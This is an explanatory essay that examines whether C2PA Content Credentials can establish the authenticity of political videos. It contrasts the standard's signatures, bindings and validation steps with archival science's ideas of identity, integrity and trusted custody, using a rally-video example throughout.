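# Whether cryptographic provenance can establish the authenticity of political media

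## Political media and the question of authenticity

Cryptographic provenance gives a photograph, video or sound recording a signed account of where it came from and how it has changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies founded in 2021. C2PA calls the signed account a Content Credential, or manifest. A camera, an editing program or a publisher adds it to the file, and software called a validator checks it and reports the result to a viewer or a platform.

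Political media are an obvious use for such a check because most voters know what a candidate has said only from recordings. Fabricated recordings are now common in campaigns. According to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), two videos that probably came from a Russian network attacked the Democratic Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and James Talarico in the last weeks of the US midterm campaign. One imitated a newscast and attributed invented allegations to a former intern of Brown's. The social media company X removed the original posts, but copies stayed online, some with hundreds of shares.

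Suppose a candidate speaks at a rally, and three videos of the candidate are online the next morning. A woman in the crowd filmed the first on her phone. It runs for three minutes, and in it the candidate says, "We will keep the county hospital open, if the state pays its share." The campaign asked her for a copy and made the second, an official forty-second version with captions and a tighter crop, which ends after the word "open". Someone unknown used AI to fabricate the third, in which the candidate, at what looks like the same lectern, says the hospital will close after the election.

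A voter who asks of any of these videos "is it authentic?" could be asking four things:

1. Who does it come from?
2. Has it changed since they made it?
3. Does it show what happened?
4. Does it appear in its proper context?

The answers can differ for the same video. The official version comes from the campaign, nobody has altered it since its release, and the candidate spoke every word in it, but it still leaves viewers believing that the candidate made a promise he or she did not make. The fabricated clip may be intact, in the sense that the file has not changed since its maker exported it. The phone video does best, but it too can mislead if someone reposts it with last year's date or as a remark about a different hospital. Such misuse is common. John Collomosse, who leads research on content authenticity at Adobe, told Cooper of BCS, the British professional body for computing, that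 most visual misinformation involves no AI and no editing. He was relying on reports from the human rights organisation WITNESS, which describe unaltered footage with a false story attached.

A known source can also publish media that depicts an event that never happened. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes advertisements from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit group. In one, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. The group published the advertisement itself, so its origin is known, and the group could have signed it with a valid signature even though an AI model generated the scene.

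### Metadata, hashes, signatures and certificates

Metadata is information about a file that is stored with its content. A phone typically records the time, the camera settings and sometimes the location in a format called Exif. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of provenance, watermarks and fingerprints, stresses that ordinary metadata is unprotected, so anyone can rewrite it. Someone who wanted to pass off the rally video as last year's could change the date in a few seconds.

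The first step towards protecting a media file is to hash it. A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short number of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is one sentence or a three-minute video. The same input always yields the same digest, but changing a single pixel yields a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. But a digest stored next to a video is of little use alone, because whoever alters the video can replace the digest with a new one.

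A digital signature closes that gap. The signer holds two mathematically related keys, a private key that must stay secret and a public key that anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, sets out the procedure. Write *H* for the hash function and *m* for the data:

- The signer computes the digest *d* = *H*(*m*), and then a signature *s* from *d* and the private key.
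- The recipient, who has received some data *m′* together with *s*, computes *d′* = *H*(*m′*) and tests *s* against *d′* with the public key.
- The test succeeds if *m′* is the data that the signer signed and *s* came from the matching private key. Otherwise it fails.

The signed data in a Content Credential include both a digest of the video and statements about it, which C2PA calls assertions. Changing the video or the assertions therefore makes the check fail. If the campaign signs its 40-second version and someone then splices in another sentence, the altered video's digest won't match the signed one.

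According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret. A thief who copied a campaign's key could sign a fabricated clip, and the signature would pass verification.

Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim that they belong to the campaign, so a validator also needs evidence of who holds them. A certificate is a signed statement by a third party, called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Web browsers rely on the same system. According to an early version of C2PA's public explainer, an authority verifies that an applicant controls a website's address before issuing a certificate for it. C2PA (2025) uses the same certificate format, X.509, but keeps its own trust list of the authorities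 whose certificates a validator should accept. A credential can therefore pass the mathematical test even if no authority on that list has certified its signer.

The certificate holder need not be a person. C2PA's current explainer describes signing with the key of the hardware or software that produced the file, and leaves identifying particular people and organisations to extensions of the standard. The signer of the phone video would most likely be the phone's camera system. Its signature would support the claim that a certain kind of phone recorded the file, and the woman's name need not appear.

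### Provenance and detection

In detection, an analyst or a program examines a finished file for signs that it was synthesized or manipulated, and judges how likely that is. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, examined the videos about Brown and Talarico and concluded that both were likely generated or manipulated with AI, MPR News reported. Detection doesn't require help from whoever made the file, which is a large advantage when that person is a forger. But its results are probabilities, and they usually arrive after the video has begun to spread.

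Provenance can be checked only if the woman's phone or the campaign's editing software has already signed the file. The check then gives a definite result on the two things a signature covers. The fabricated clip may have nothing to check. Many AI image and video generators now attach a Content Credential recording that AI made the file, but a forger can choose a generator that doesn't, or remove the credential afterwards.

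Collomosse gave Cooper two reasons for preferring provenance to detection. He said that detectors are unreliable and forgers keep adapting to them, and that finding AI use means less and less as routine operations such as enlarging an image come to rely on AI. The second reason applies well to the campaign's version, which an editor might have sharpened with an AI tool without deceiving anybody. It is weaker for the fabricated clip, because a voter wants to know whether the candidate was filmed at all. C2PA presents provenance as a complement to detection and fact-checking, and the technology doesn't require a choice between them.

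### Origin of the standard

C2PA brought together two projects with different aims. In November 2019 Adobe, with the New York Times Company and Twitter, announced the Content Authenticity Initiative. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) focused chiefly on attribution, which would let creators identify themselves and show how far they had modified their work. The BBC, CBC Radio Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times founded Project Origin the same year to counter disinformation. Under its approach, a broadcaster would attach signals to its reports so that audiences could confirm their integrity. On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic formed C2PA to write a single specification for both projects. C2PA (2021) said it would address disinformation and online content fraud through standards for certifying the source and history of media.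 A draft followed in September 2021. C2PA (2026) announced support for live video with version 2.3, and by July 2026 the standard had reached version 2.4. This history also includes ARCHANGEL, a project that Collomosse led with the UK National Archives before joining Adobe. It recorded the provenance of digital records, such as video from the UK Supreme Court, in a database that several national archives maintained together.

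### The claim under test

The political case for signing, as Collomosse states it, is that if a politician routinely signs, "fake content purporting to be from them will not carry their signature." Spelled out for the general public, this argument needs five premises.

1. A credential that validates really comes from the named signer, and the file is unchanged.
2. What the signer states is accurate.
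3. The credential reaches the viewer.
4. Enough genuine media carries a signature for a missing credential to mean something.
5. Viewers understand the credential and judge better for it.

*Conclusion:* signed provenance lets the public tell authentic political media from false.

C2PA's formal documents claim less than this. Its current explainer calls Content Credentials part of the solution to misinformation and says their effectiveness depends on widespread adoption and user awareness, which treats premises 4 and 5 as conditions still to be met. The explainer also disclaims any judgement on whether the provenance data are true, so premise 2 depends on the signer and on whatever reasons a viewer has to believe the signer. The stronger claim is still worth testing because a voter told to "look for the credential" will hear something close to it.

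Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 concern files that carry a credential, such as the campaign's version. Cryptography directly supports premise 1. Premise 3 depends on everything that happens to a file between signing and viewing, and C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) warns that taking a screenshot, or re-exporting a file through the wrong tool, can strip the credential. It also advises publishers to explain the credential icon in plain language, since most people will not know the standard yet.

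The argument about the fabricated clip depends on Premise 4, since the clip will probably have no credential. Collomosse's sentence covers less here than it seems to. The absence of the campaign's signature is a reason to doubt that a video is an official release, but it does not distinguish the fabricated clip from the woman's phone video, because the campaign signed neither. A campaign has good reason to withhold its signature from a genuine recording that embarrasses the candidate, so a voter who checked only for the candidate's signature could not tell such a recording from a fake. A missing credential would count against the clip only if phones and cameras generally signed what they record and the credentials survived. Young and colleagues recognize the danger and call for work on display and media literacy so that legitimate media without provenance does not lose credibility. C2PA has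 changed its answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials from "No" in its earlier explainer to "Maybe" in the current one, while the deployment guidance recommends caution when a credential is missing or invalid.

Whether the conclusion holds also depends on which of the four questions "authentic" refers to. If an authentic video is one that comes from its stated source and has not changed, a signature is the right kind of evidence, and most of the difficulty is in getting the credential to viewers and making it understandable to them. C2PA defines authenticity in this way, as a property of content whose facts a cryptographic check can show to be free of tampering. Archivists use similar words, calling a record authentic when it is what it purports to be and is free of tampering or corruption, but they require other kinds of proof.

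If "authentic" means that the video shows what happened, the argument depends on premise 2, and even that may be too weak. The campaign could disclose that it cropped the phone video, added captions and cut it to forty seconds. The credential would validate and every assertion in it would be correct, but the video would still omit the condition about the state's share. If a voter takes "authentic" to mean "in its proper context", the argument doesn't show that the video is authentic even if all five premises are true, because none of them mentions the caption that a stranger writes above a reposted video.

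## What archival science means by an authentic record

Archivists took their idea of an authentic record from diplomatics, the study of charters and other official documents, which began as a way of exposing forgeries. Duranti (1989) recounts in *Diplomatics* that in the ancient world a document was authentic because a temple, treasury or archive had preserved it, not because of any quality of the document itself. Eventually people began to deposit forgeries in records offices to make them authentic, and in the sixth century Justinian's civil code introduced practical rules for recognizing them.

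Those rules covered only contemporary documents. Renaissance scholars turned to older ones, and in the fifteenth century Lorenzo Valla proved that the Donation of Constantine, a supposed fourth-century grant from the emperor to the pope, was a forgery. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck published general principles for judging old parchments, applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I, and wrongly declared it false. His error discredited a class of royal charters, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. He had compared the material, ink, language, script, seals and other features of about two hundred documents, and could describe how a genuine document from a particular time and place should look.

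Diplomatics then became largely a tool of medievalists. Heather MacNeil's *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* (2004) traces its revival to Paola Carucci, who applied it to modern Italian administration in 1987, and to Luciana Duranti of the University of British Columbia, who adapted it to modern bureaucracies in six articles between 1989 and 1992. In 1999 Duranti became director of InterPARES, an international project on the long-term preservation of authentic electronic records. MacNeil chaired its Authenticity Task Force.

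The task force predicted that, just as seals and script had identified a genuine charter, comparable features of an electronic record, such as a letterhead or a registration number, would identify a genuine electronic record. Its researchers tested this on 22 working systems, including student databases and a website for trademark applications. Only twelve contained records as diplomatics defines them, because the contents of many others kept changing. Even in those twelve, the researchers could rarely tell what the presence or absence of a particular feature meant for authenticity. The organisations relied on controls over the whole system, chiefly passwords and other limits on access. MacNeil later criticized the team for changing its selection criteria after two rounds in order to find more systems that fitted the model. The result of twelve out of 22 therefore probably overstates how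 well the model fits working systems. The final requirements drew on what the researchers learned about everyday practice, and most of them concern how an organisation makes and keeps its records.

### Identity and integrity

In archival science, a record is a document that a person or organisation makes or receives in the course of an activity and sets aside for action or reference. The campaign's copy of the phone video would count as a record once the campaign had filed it for use in making the official version. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* (2002) reports the task force's conclusion that an archivist must establish a record's identity and demonstrate its integrity to show that it is authentic.

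A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from every other record, including its dates, the action or matter it belongs to, any attachments, and the people who took part in making it. The task force distinguished roles that people often confuse. The author has the authority to issue the record, the writer composes its content, the originator holds the electronic address that generated or sent it, and the addressee is its intended recipient. The creator is the person or organisation among whose records it exists. The woman at the rally is the author of the phone video, but the campaign is the creator of the copy in its own files. To an archivist, that copy's provenance is the campaign and the work for which it kept the video, whereas C2PA uses "provenance" to mean the recorded facts of a file's origin and changes.

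The last element of identity is the archival bond, the relationship between a record and the others that belong to the same activity. A record has this bond from the moment someone makes or receives it and sets it aside, and the record's purpose determines what the bond is. A file number or classification code usually expresses it. The bond would connect the phone video with the email that asked for it, the instructions to the editor and the message approving the cut. A researcher who found only the forty-second version could not tell why it ends after the word "open", though the rest of the file might show who chose that ending and when. Many of the systems in the case studies did not capture the bond.

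Integrity means the record is complete and uncorrupted "in all its essential respects". The word "essential" becomes important once an archive has to copy the record.

### Reliability, accuracy and authentication

An authentic record can be untrue. Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), calls a record reliable when it can stand for the fact it is about. For example, an official can treat the holder of a reliable citizenship certificate as a citizen without further inquiry. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is, such as whether it has a date and a signature, and on how strictly rules govern its creation. Duranti compares a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office with one that the manager emails straight to an employee. Both are originals, but the employee can safely act on the signed memo and should check the information in the email. An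 electronic seal or time stamp could make the email an authentic record, but it would not make it more reliable. In a 2008 policy framework for the second phase of InterPARES, Duranti, Suderman and Todd make reliability the sole responsibility of whoever makes the record, so an archive cannot add it afterwards.

A record is accurate if its content is correct. MacNeil, in *Providing Grounds for Trust* (2000), quotes the computer scientist Clifford Lynch: "An authentic document may faithfully transmit complete falsehoods." If a campaign treasurer files a report full of invented donations and an archive keeps it intact, the report is authentic. Historians can use it as good evidence of what the treasurer claimed, but not of who gave money.

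An accurate document can also fail to be authentic. Suppose the campaign loses the woman's letter allowing it to use her video, and an assistant retypes it from memory, word for word, with her name and the original date. Everything in the new letter is correct, but it is not the one she sent. An honest transcript, which archivists call a simple copy because it reproduces only the content, does count as authentic if the official keeper attests that it matches the record.

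Such an attestation is a form of authentication, which the task force defines as a declaration that a record is authentic, made at a specific point in time by someone with the authority to make it. A clerk who stamps a certified copy authenticates it. But the clerk may be wrong, or someone may alter the copy the next day, and many authentic records never receive a stamp.

Forgeries that people have believed are harder to classify. In a Warsaw lecture, *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, Duranti (2022) distinguished diplomatic from archival authenticity. A specialist in diplomatics rejects a document if its form does not fit its purported time, place and author. Archivists have traditionally considered how the creator used it. If an organisation trusted a forged document and acted on it in its ordinary business, the document is authentic with respect to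 that organisation. Suppose the fabricated rally clip deceives the candidate's own party, which opens an inquiry and files the clip. The clip is still a forged recording of a speech, but it is also an authentic record of what the party relied on. That is useful to a historian of the inquiry but does not help a voter. For digital records, InterPARES returned to the diplomatic approach and assessed identity and integrity separately, because a digital record's content can change while its place in the files stays the same.

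### The benchmark requirements

The task force wrote two sets of requirements. The benchmark requirements, A.1 to A.8, concern records that are still with the organisation that created them. An archivist uses them to decide whether to presume that the records are authentic, and looks for evidence of the following:

- A.1, record attributes: the organisation has stated each record's identity explicitly and linked that information to the record. It has also noted which office handled the record, which office keeps the official copy, and what annotations and technical changes people have made.
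- A.2, access privileges: it has decided who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, and it enforces those limits.
- A.3, loss and corruption: it has procedures to prevent, discover and correct them, such as regular backups and a log of changes.
- A.4, media and technology: it protects records against decaying storage media and obsolete technology.
- A.5, documentary forms: it has settled what form the records of each procedure must take.
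- A.6, authentication: where the law or its own needs call for authentication, it has rules on which records need it, who provides it and by what means.
- A.7, authoritative record: where several copies exist, it has a procedure for identifying the official one.
- A.8, transfer: when records leave the working system, it has determined which documentation must go with them.

The more of these requirements an organisation meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption of authenticity. If the campaign kept the phone video in a shared folder where any volunteer could overwrite it, the campaign would do badly on A.2 and A.3 even if nobody had altered the file. If it logged every change and marked one copy as the master, an archivist would have better grounds for trusting the video. The task force gave no formula for scoring this evidence, so two careful archivists could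 disagree about the same video.

### From custody to preservation

Archivists could treat continuous custody of a paper record as sufficient grounds for its authenticity. If a trustworthy office had held a charter since the day it arrived, they had little reason to suspect a substitution. That argument is weaker for electronic records because nobody can store them in the form people read. A computer stores the header, text and attachments of an email separately and assembles them each time someone opens it. An archive can preserve only the ability to reproduce the record, and the reproduction can go wrong even if the stored data never left the archive's custody.

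InterPARES therefore expanded the chain of custody into a chain of preservation, which covers storing the record, maintaining it, retrieving it and presenting it. The creator is responsible for the chain until it transfers the record, and the archive from then on. The archive's part is the subject of the baseline requirements:

- B.1, controls: the archive maintains unbroken custody, implements and monitors security procedures, and ensures that copying does not change the record's content or any required annotations and elements of form.
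- B.2, documentation of copying: it records the date of each reproduction, the person responsible, how the copy relates to the record it received, and what effect the copying had. If it knows that a copy is not fully faithful, it documents this where users can readily find it.
- B.3, archival description: its description of the records explains their context and the changes they have undergone since their creation.

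The archive must meet all three requirements before it can attest that its copies are authentic. It must also be a trusted custodian, which means it has no reason to alter the records or let others alter them, and can carry out procedures to prevent or at least minimize loss and change. Archives already served this role in ancient Rome, where citizens deposited private records in the Tabularium, a public archive, to make them authentic. The campaign would be a poor custodian of the phone video, however good its backups were, because it has a motive to cut the words about the state's share.

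The task force considered an electronic record intact if the message it was meant to communicate to achieve its purpose was unaltered, even if the bits had changed. An authentic copy of an email may consist of the text, the date and the names of the sender and recipients, even if it looks different on the screen. An authentic copy of a map has to keep its colours and other presentation features, but the archive may change the file format. Archives need this latitude because file formats become obsolete. If integrity required identical bits, converting a record to a format that people could still open would destroy its authenticity.

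An archive could convert the phone video of the rally to a new format, changing most of its bits, and still preserve its integrity. Cutting "if the state pays its share" would damage that integrity, even if the format stayed the same. A copy at lower resolution is harder to judge. It would be good enough for someone who wants to know what the candidate said, but perhaps not for someone who wants to see whether the lips match the words. Because integrity depends on the record's purpose, a person has to judge it and can't just compare hashes. The campaign's forty-second version is badly incomplete as a copy of the woman's recording, but it may be intact as a record of what the campaign released.

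### Presumption and verification

According to MacNeil, the standard of trust behind both sets of requirements is "circumstantial probability rather than certainty". An archivist could usually verify a paper record from the paper itself. Duranti argues that the authenticity of a digital record is always an inference from other facts, such as the rules of the system that held it. For example, if only one employee may enter the system and the logs show that nobody else did, the inference that nobody else altered the records is quite strong. Canadian evidence law similarly allows a party to prove the integrity of the system that stored an electronic document, instead of producing the original, which the older rule called for whenever possible.

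The task force also borrowed a legal presumption in favour of records that an organisation relies on in its ordinary business, because the organisation needs those records to be right. As MacNeil points out, that motive for accuracy fades once the business is over, so the archivist needs further evidence.

The case for a record's authenticity also weakens with each additional step it depends on. Suppose that trusting the archive's copy of the phone video depends on four things: the campaign received the file intact, its access controls worked, its log was complete, and the transfer to the archive changed nothing essential. If each is 95 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Because these probabilities multiply, careful storage in the archive cannot make up for earlier careless handling. The task force didn't assign numbers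 like these, and a real archivist would struggle to justify them.

When the presumption is weak, the archivist turns to verification, which means examining the records and gathering evidence from other sources. An archivist who doubted the campaign's copy could compare it with the file on the woman's phone or with a backup, look for it in a register of incoming material, study the audit trail (the log of what people did to the file), commission a forensic analysis, or ask a trusted third party to testify. The phone would probably be the best place to start, since the campaign never controlled it.

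When verification fails, an archive cannot repair the record by taking it in. MacNeil writes that "an archives is not a rehabilitation centre" for records whose identity or integrity the creator has lost. The archive can only undertake to keep them as authentic as they were when it received them.

### Digital signatures as seals

The task force classed the digital signature as a kind of seal. A medieval seal closed a document, guaranteed its integrity, proved ownership, and showed that the text expressed the sealer's will. The king's seal also put a document's terms beyond dispute, because nobody could dispute the king's word. All this depended on careful control of the matrix, the engraved stamp that made the impression, just as a digital signature depends on careful control of its private key. An owner who lost a matrix disclaimed it publicly, and by the fourteenth century custom called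 for destroying a king's matrix at his death.

MacNeil notes that the analogy between seals and digital signatures is imperfect. A medieval lord used one seal for every document, whereas a computer produces a different signature for each record. People could also recognize a seal by sight, while a digital signature is a string of numbers that means nothing to a reader.

The task force concluded in 2002 that digital signatures can support authentication but are not sufficient to assess or maintain authenticity "over time and across technologies", and it called for more research. Twenty years later, Duranti argued more firmly that archives cannot carry a signature over to a new system with the record, because the signature covers an exact sequence of bits that archives must eventually change. The certificates behind signatures also expire, after five years by Duranti's account. Duranti treats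 the signature like a seal, without which a document is still complete, and so proposes that the recipient verify the signature on arrival, note in the metadata that it did so and when, and then remove the signature. Later readers cannot check the signature themselves and must rely on the archive's statement, which is reasonable only if the archive is a trusted custodian.

Duranti also rejects as a substitute blockchain, a shared ledger that users can add to but not delete from. An entry can show that a record existed by a certain date, but the record may already have been forged when someone registered it. The ledger also lists entries from unrelated organisations in order of upload, so the archival bond disappears.

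Most of this criticism concerns preservation over years or decades. Duranti accepts that a signature ensures authenticity across space, when information moves from one person to another. A voter who sees a video the week before an election mainly needs this kind of authenticity. The archival objection matters more when a speech from twenty years ago becomes a campaign issue.

### Power over the archive

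Under the InterPARES scheme, a copy is authentic if its official keeper attests that it is, until someone proves otherwise. Critics within archival studies see some resemblance to the ancient rule that depositing a document in a public archive made it authentic. They argue that authenticity is partly a product of power, because whoever controls an archive decides what enters it, how the catalogue describes it and what disappears.

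Duranti notes that civil-law countries presume that any record made by a sovereign authority, or in its name, is authentic. *A metadata model for authenticity in digital archival descriptions* (Pacheco, Guardado Da Silva and Vieira De Freitas, 2023) cites Elizabeth Yakel's argument that archivists turn their finding aids into political statements when they choose what to reveal and conceal. *Whose truth?* (Duranti, 2019) mentions that the British systematically destroyed records as they left their colonies.

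The main reply comes from MacNeil, who argues that a trusted custodian must give grounds for declaring its records authentic. MacNeil compares the archivist to a judge who admits a document as evidence, and the archive's users to a jury that decides how much weight it deserves. Under Requirement B.2, the archive must document how it made each copy and where the copy does not fully reproduce the original. A researcher can use this documentation to challenge the archive's attestation, much as Valla challenged a grant to the papacy.

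The baseline requirements are a good answer to the charge that a record is authentic merely because an archive says so. They are a weaker answer to selection and destruction, because they apply only to what the archive has received. If the campaign hands over its forty-second video and deletes its copy of the woman's recording, the archive can meet all three requirements and certify an authentic copy of the official version, even though that version omits the condition about the state's share.

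## What a Content Credential records and how it is checked

Suppose the woman at the rally filmed on a phone that signs its recordings and sent the campaign the original file. The campaign then made its official version in an editing program that also supports Content Credentials. The finished video contains one credential from the phone and another from the editing program. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification (2026) defines what these credentials contain and how they are checked. C2PA's explainer for version 2.4 describes the same sequence from capture to viewing.

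### From the phone to the official video

When the woman stops filming, her phone writes several assertions about the recording. One records that the camera created it. Others give the camera's details, the time and perhaps the location, or contain a thumbnail. Another assertion, the hard binding, contains a hash of the video data. Every credential for new or edited content must have exactly one hard binding.

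The phone then writes a claim, which contains the hash of each assertion and the name of the hardware or software that produced the credential. It signs the claim with its private key, attaches its certificate, and stores the assertions, claim and signature in the video file.

The signature therefore protects the video through a chain of hashes. Write *H* for the hash function, *V* for the video data, *A*₁ for the hard binding and *A*₂, *A*₃ and so on for the other assertions:

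- *A*₁ contains *H*(*V*).
- The claim *C* contains *H*(*A*₁), *H*(*A*₂), *H*(*A*₃) and so on.
- The phone computes the signature from *C* and its private key.

If a forger splices a sentence into the video, *H*(*V*) no longer matches the value in *A*₁. The forger can update *A*₁, but then *H*(*A*₁) no longer matches the claim. If the forger updates the claim too, the signature no longer verifies, and the forger can't produce a new signature from the phone without the phone's private key.

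A signature can cover statements that the signer does not vouch for. The claim lists "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, separately from "gathered" assertions, which came from somewhere else. If a campaign worker types the name of the town into the editing program, the name belongs among the gathered assertions. The signature shows that nobody has changed the name since it was signed, but C2PA does not attribute the name to the signer. A location in the file's ordinary Exif metadata is also not attributed to the signer unless the phone copies it into a created assertion.

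The campaign's editor opens the phone video, crops it, adds captions and cuts everything after the word "open". On export, the editing program writes its own credential. An actions assertion lists the opening of an existing file, the crop, the captions and the cut. A new hard binding covers the 40-second file, which the phone's hash does not match.

In C2PA's terms, the phone video is an ingredient of the official version. The editing program validates the phone's credential, copies it into the new file, and adds an ingredient assertion that refers to the credential and records the validation result. Later validators need that record because the official version doesn't include the woman's full recording. Without the recording, they can't hash it again and compare the result with the phone's hard binding. According to C2PA's explainer, a viewer has to rely on the check the editing program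 made when it added the ingredient.

The recorded history can also have gaps. If the editor had shortened the video in an app without C2PA support and used the editing program only for the captions, no action would record the cut. According to the explainer, the signer of the next credential implicitly attests to such changes. Version 2.3 recommends that an actions assertion state whether it includes every action, so viewers can at least see when the list may be incomplete.

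### Time-stamps

Certificates expire, so a validator needs evidence of when the editing program signed. The program should therefore send a hash derived from its signature to a time-stamping authority, a service that returns a signed statement of the current time. The program stores this time-stamp with the signature.

Suppose the program signs the official video on 10 October 2026 with a certificate that expires on 31 March 2027, and someone checks the video during the 2028 campaign. If the signature has a trusted time-stamp, the validator uses the October 2026 date, when the certificate was in force, and the credential passes. Without a trusted time-stamp, the validator uses the current date and the credential fails, even though nobody has changed the file.

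If a phone has no connection, as may happen at a crowded rally, C2PA allows someone to add the time-stamp later in an update manifest, an extra credential that adds information without changing the content. The phone can also record a signing time from its own clock, but a validator does not use that time to decide whether the certificate was in force.

A time-stamp shows only that the signature existed by a certain date. If someone reposts the 2026 video in 2028 as new footage, the stamp disproves the caption. It doesn't disprove a caption that dates the footage to 2025, because a signer can obtain a stamp long after filming. To check that caption, the viewer would have to rely on the time the phone recorded.

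### Hard and soft bindings

A hard binding is sensitive to even a one-bit change. If a file consists of the five letters "hello", its SHA-256 digest begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes one bit, and the digest then begins 185f8db3. If the validator computes the second digest where the first was recorded, it reports a mismatch, but the digests do not show whether the change was trivial or important.

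Re-encoding has the same effect on a much larger scale. Social media platforms often recompress uploaded videos to save bandwidth. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in the official video have brightness values of 52, 55, 61 and 66, which recompression changes to 52, 56, 60 and 66. No viewer would notice, and the candidate still says the same words, but the data has changed, so the hash no longer matches. The signature on the claim still passes because the claim has not changed. The platform could preserve the history by validating the upload, treating it as an ingredient and signing a new credential for the compressed copy.

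C2PA designed hard bindings to match one file and reject every other, even a copy that has only been resized or compressed. A failed match doesn't show whether someone changed the file or the validator found the wrong credential.

A soft binding identifies the content rather than the exact data. It is either a fingerprint, which software computes from features of the picture or sound, or an invisible watermark. It can still match the official video after compression, so it can help a validator find a stored copy of a lost credential. But fingerprints are not unique, and a soft binding that still matches after compression may also match after a small deceptive edit. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding. A credential may have several soft bindings or none.

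### The validator's checks

The specification lists the phases of validation in no particular order, although a validator has to examine the time-stamp before it can judge the certificate. For the official video, the checks could run as follows:

1. *Find the credential.* The validator looks inside the file and, if it finds nothing there, can follow a link to a credential stored elsewhere. If there are several credentials, the last one is the active one, in this case the editing program's.
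2. *Read the claim.* There must be only one, and it must name the program, list the assertions and point to the signature.
3. *Check the time-stamp.* It must match the signature and come from an authority that the validator accepts. If it fails, the validator ignores it and uses the current time.
4. *Check the certificate.* It must permit this kind of signing, lead to an authority on the validator's trust list, and have been in force at the relevant time. The validator also looks for evidence that the issuer had revoked it.
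5. *Check the signature.* The validator tests it against the claim, with the public key in the certificate.
6. *Check the assertions.* The validator hashes each one and compares the result with the claim. It also rejects a credential that contains an assertion the claim doesn't list.
7. *Check the ingredients.* The validator confirms that the phone's credential is the one to which the editing program referred.
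8. *Check the video.* The validator hashes the video data and compares the result with the active credential's hard binding.

The check for revocation is weaker than the others. A validator may skip the online query, which could reveal to an outsider which file someone is viewing, but it must report that it skipped the query. If an issuer provides no way to look up revoked certificates, the validator treats the certificate as good.

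C2PA defines three states for a credential, each of which includes the one before it, and a separate state for the file, which it calls an asset:

| State | What the validator has established | What a viewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed credential | It has the required parts, and they satisfy the format's rules. | Software can read it, but its origin is still open. |
| Valid credential | The signature matches the claim, the certificate was in force, and the validator found no revocation. | Nobody has changed the credential since signing. |
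| Trusted credential | The certificate leads to an authority on a list that the validator accepts. | An accepted authority certified the signer. |
| Valid asset | The credential is valid or trusted, and the file matches its hard binding. | The part of the file under the hash has not changed since signing. |

A valid credential is much weaker evidence than a trusted one. Under the specification, a viewer may attribute a valid credential's claim to the program it names. But unless an accepted authority vouches for the certificate, anyone could have entered the name of a well-known editing program.

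The specification is also inconsistent about whether a credential can be valid without being trusted. Its definitions allow this, but under its instructions for checking signatures, a validator rejects a claim whose certificate cannot be traced to an accepted authority before it tests the signature. Read literally, those instructions mean an untrusted credential can never be valid. Two developers could therefore reasonably build validators that report different results for the same file.

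Software should not display information from a credential or file that does not reach the valid state. If it displays the information anyway, it must warn the viewer and make clear that the information can't be attributed to the signer. The conclusions in the table also assume that the mechanisms work as intended. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specifications, advises against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

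### Trust lists and the conformance programme

Early versions of the standard allowed a credential to identify people and organisations directly. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed those features and introduced the C2PA trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) accordingly describe the certificate as evidence of the tool used.

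The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes two lists, one of authorities that certify signing products and one of time-stamping authorities. C2PA restricts certificates from authorities on the signing list to products that its conformance programme has approved, so a company that makes an editing program can't simply buy one.

C2PA began its conformance programme in 2025. The programme covers products that create credentials, products that validate them, and certificate authorities, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that conform. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes two security levels at launch, the higher of which has stricter requirements and hardware protection. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level.

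The authority writes the level into the product's signing certificate, so a validator can read it. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on how the product protects its signing process. A particular copy may have a lower level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. A high level on the phone's certificate is a reason to believe that the phone's own camera system made the signature, but it is not evidence of what was in front of the camera.

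C2PA describes these products as "evaluated and approved", but it is less clear how closely it examines them. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, reports that participants in the first phase only had to declare that they met the requirements, because auditing was complicated and the organisers wanted to start quickly. The evaluation of early participants may therefore have relied heavily on the companies' own claims.

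Trust also depends on the viewer's software. A validator must include the C2PA list but may accept others, and it should let users add authorities. It may also let users keep a private list of individual signers they trust. The credential on an official video could therefore be trusted in a newsroom's validator but untrusted in a voter's browser.

### Identifying the campaign

A trusted signature on the official video identifies the editing program but not who used it. An opponent could buy the same program, make a misleading video of the candidate, and obtain an equally trusted credential. The core standard is therefore not enough for a voter to determine whether the campaign issued a video.

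C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* directs people and organisations to extensions from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Creator Assertions* page lists the group's projects, including a profile for organisational identity and guidance on displaying identities to users.

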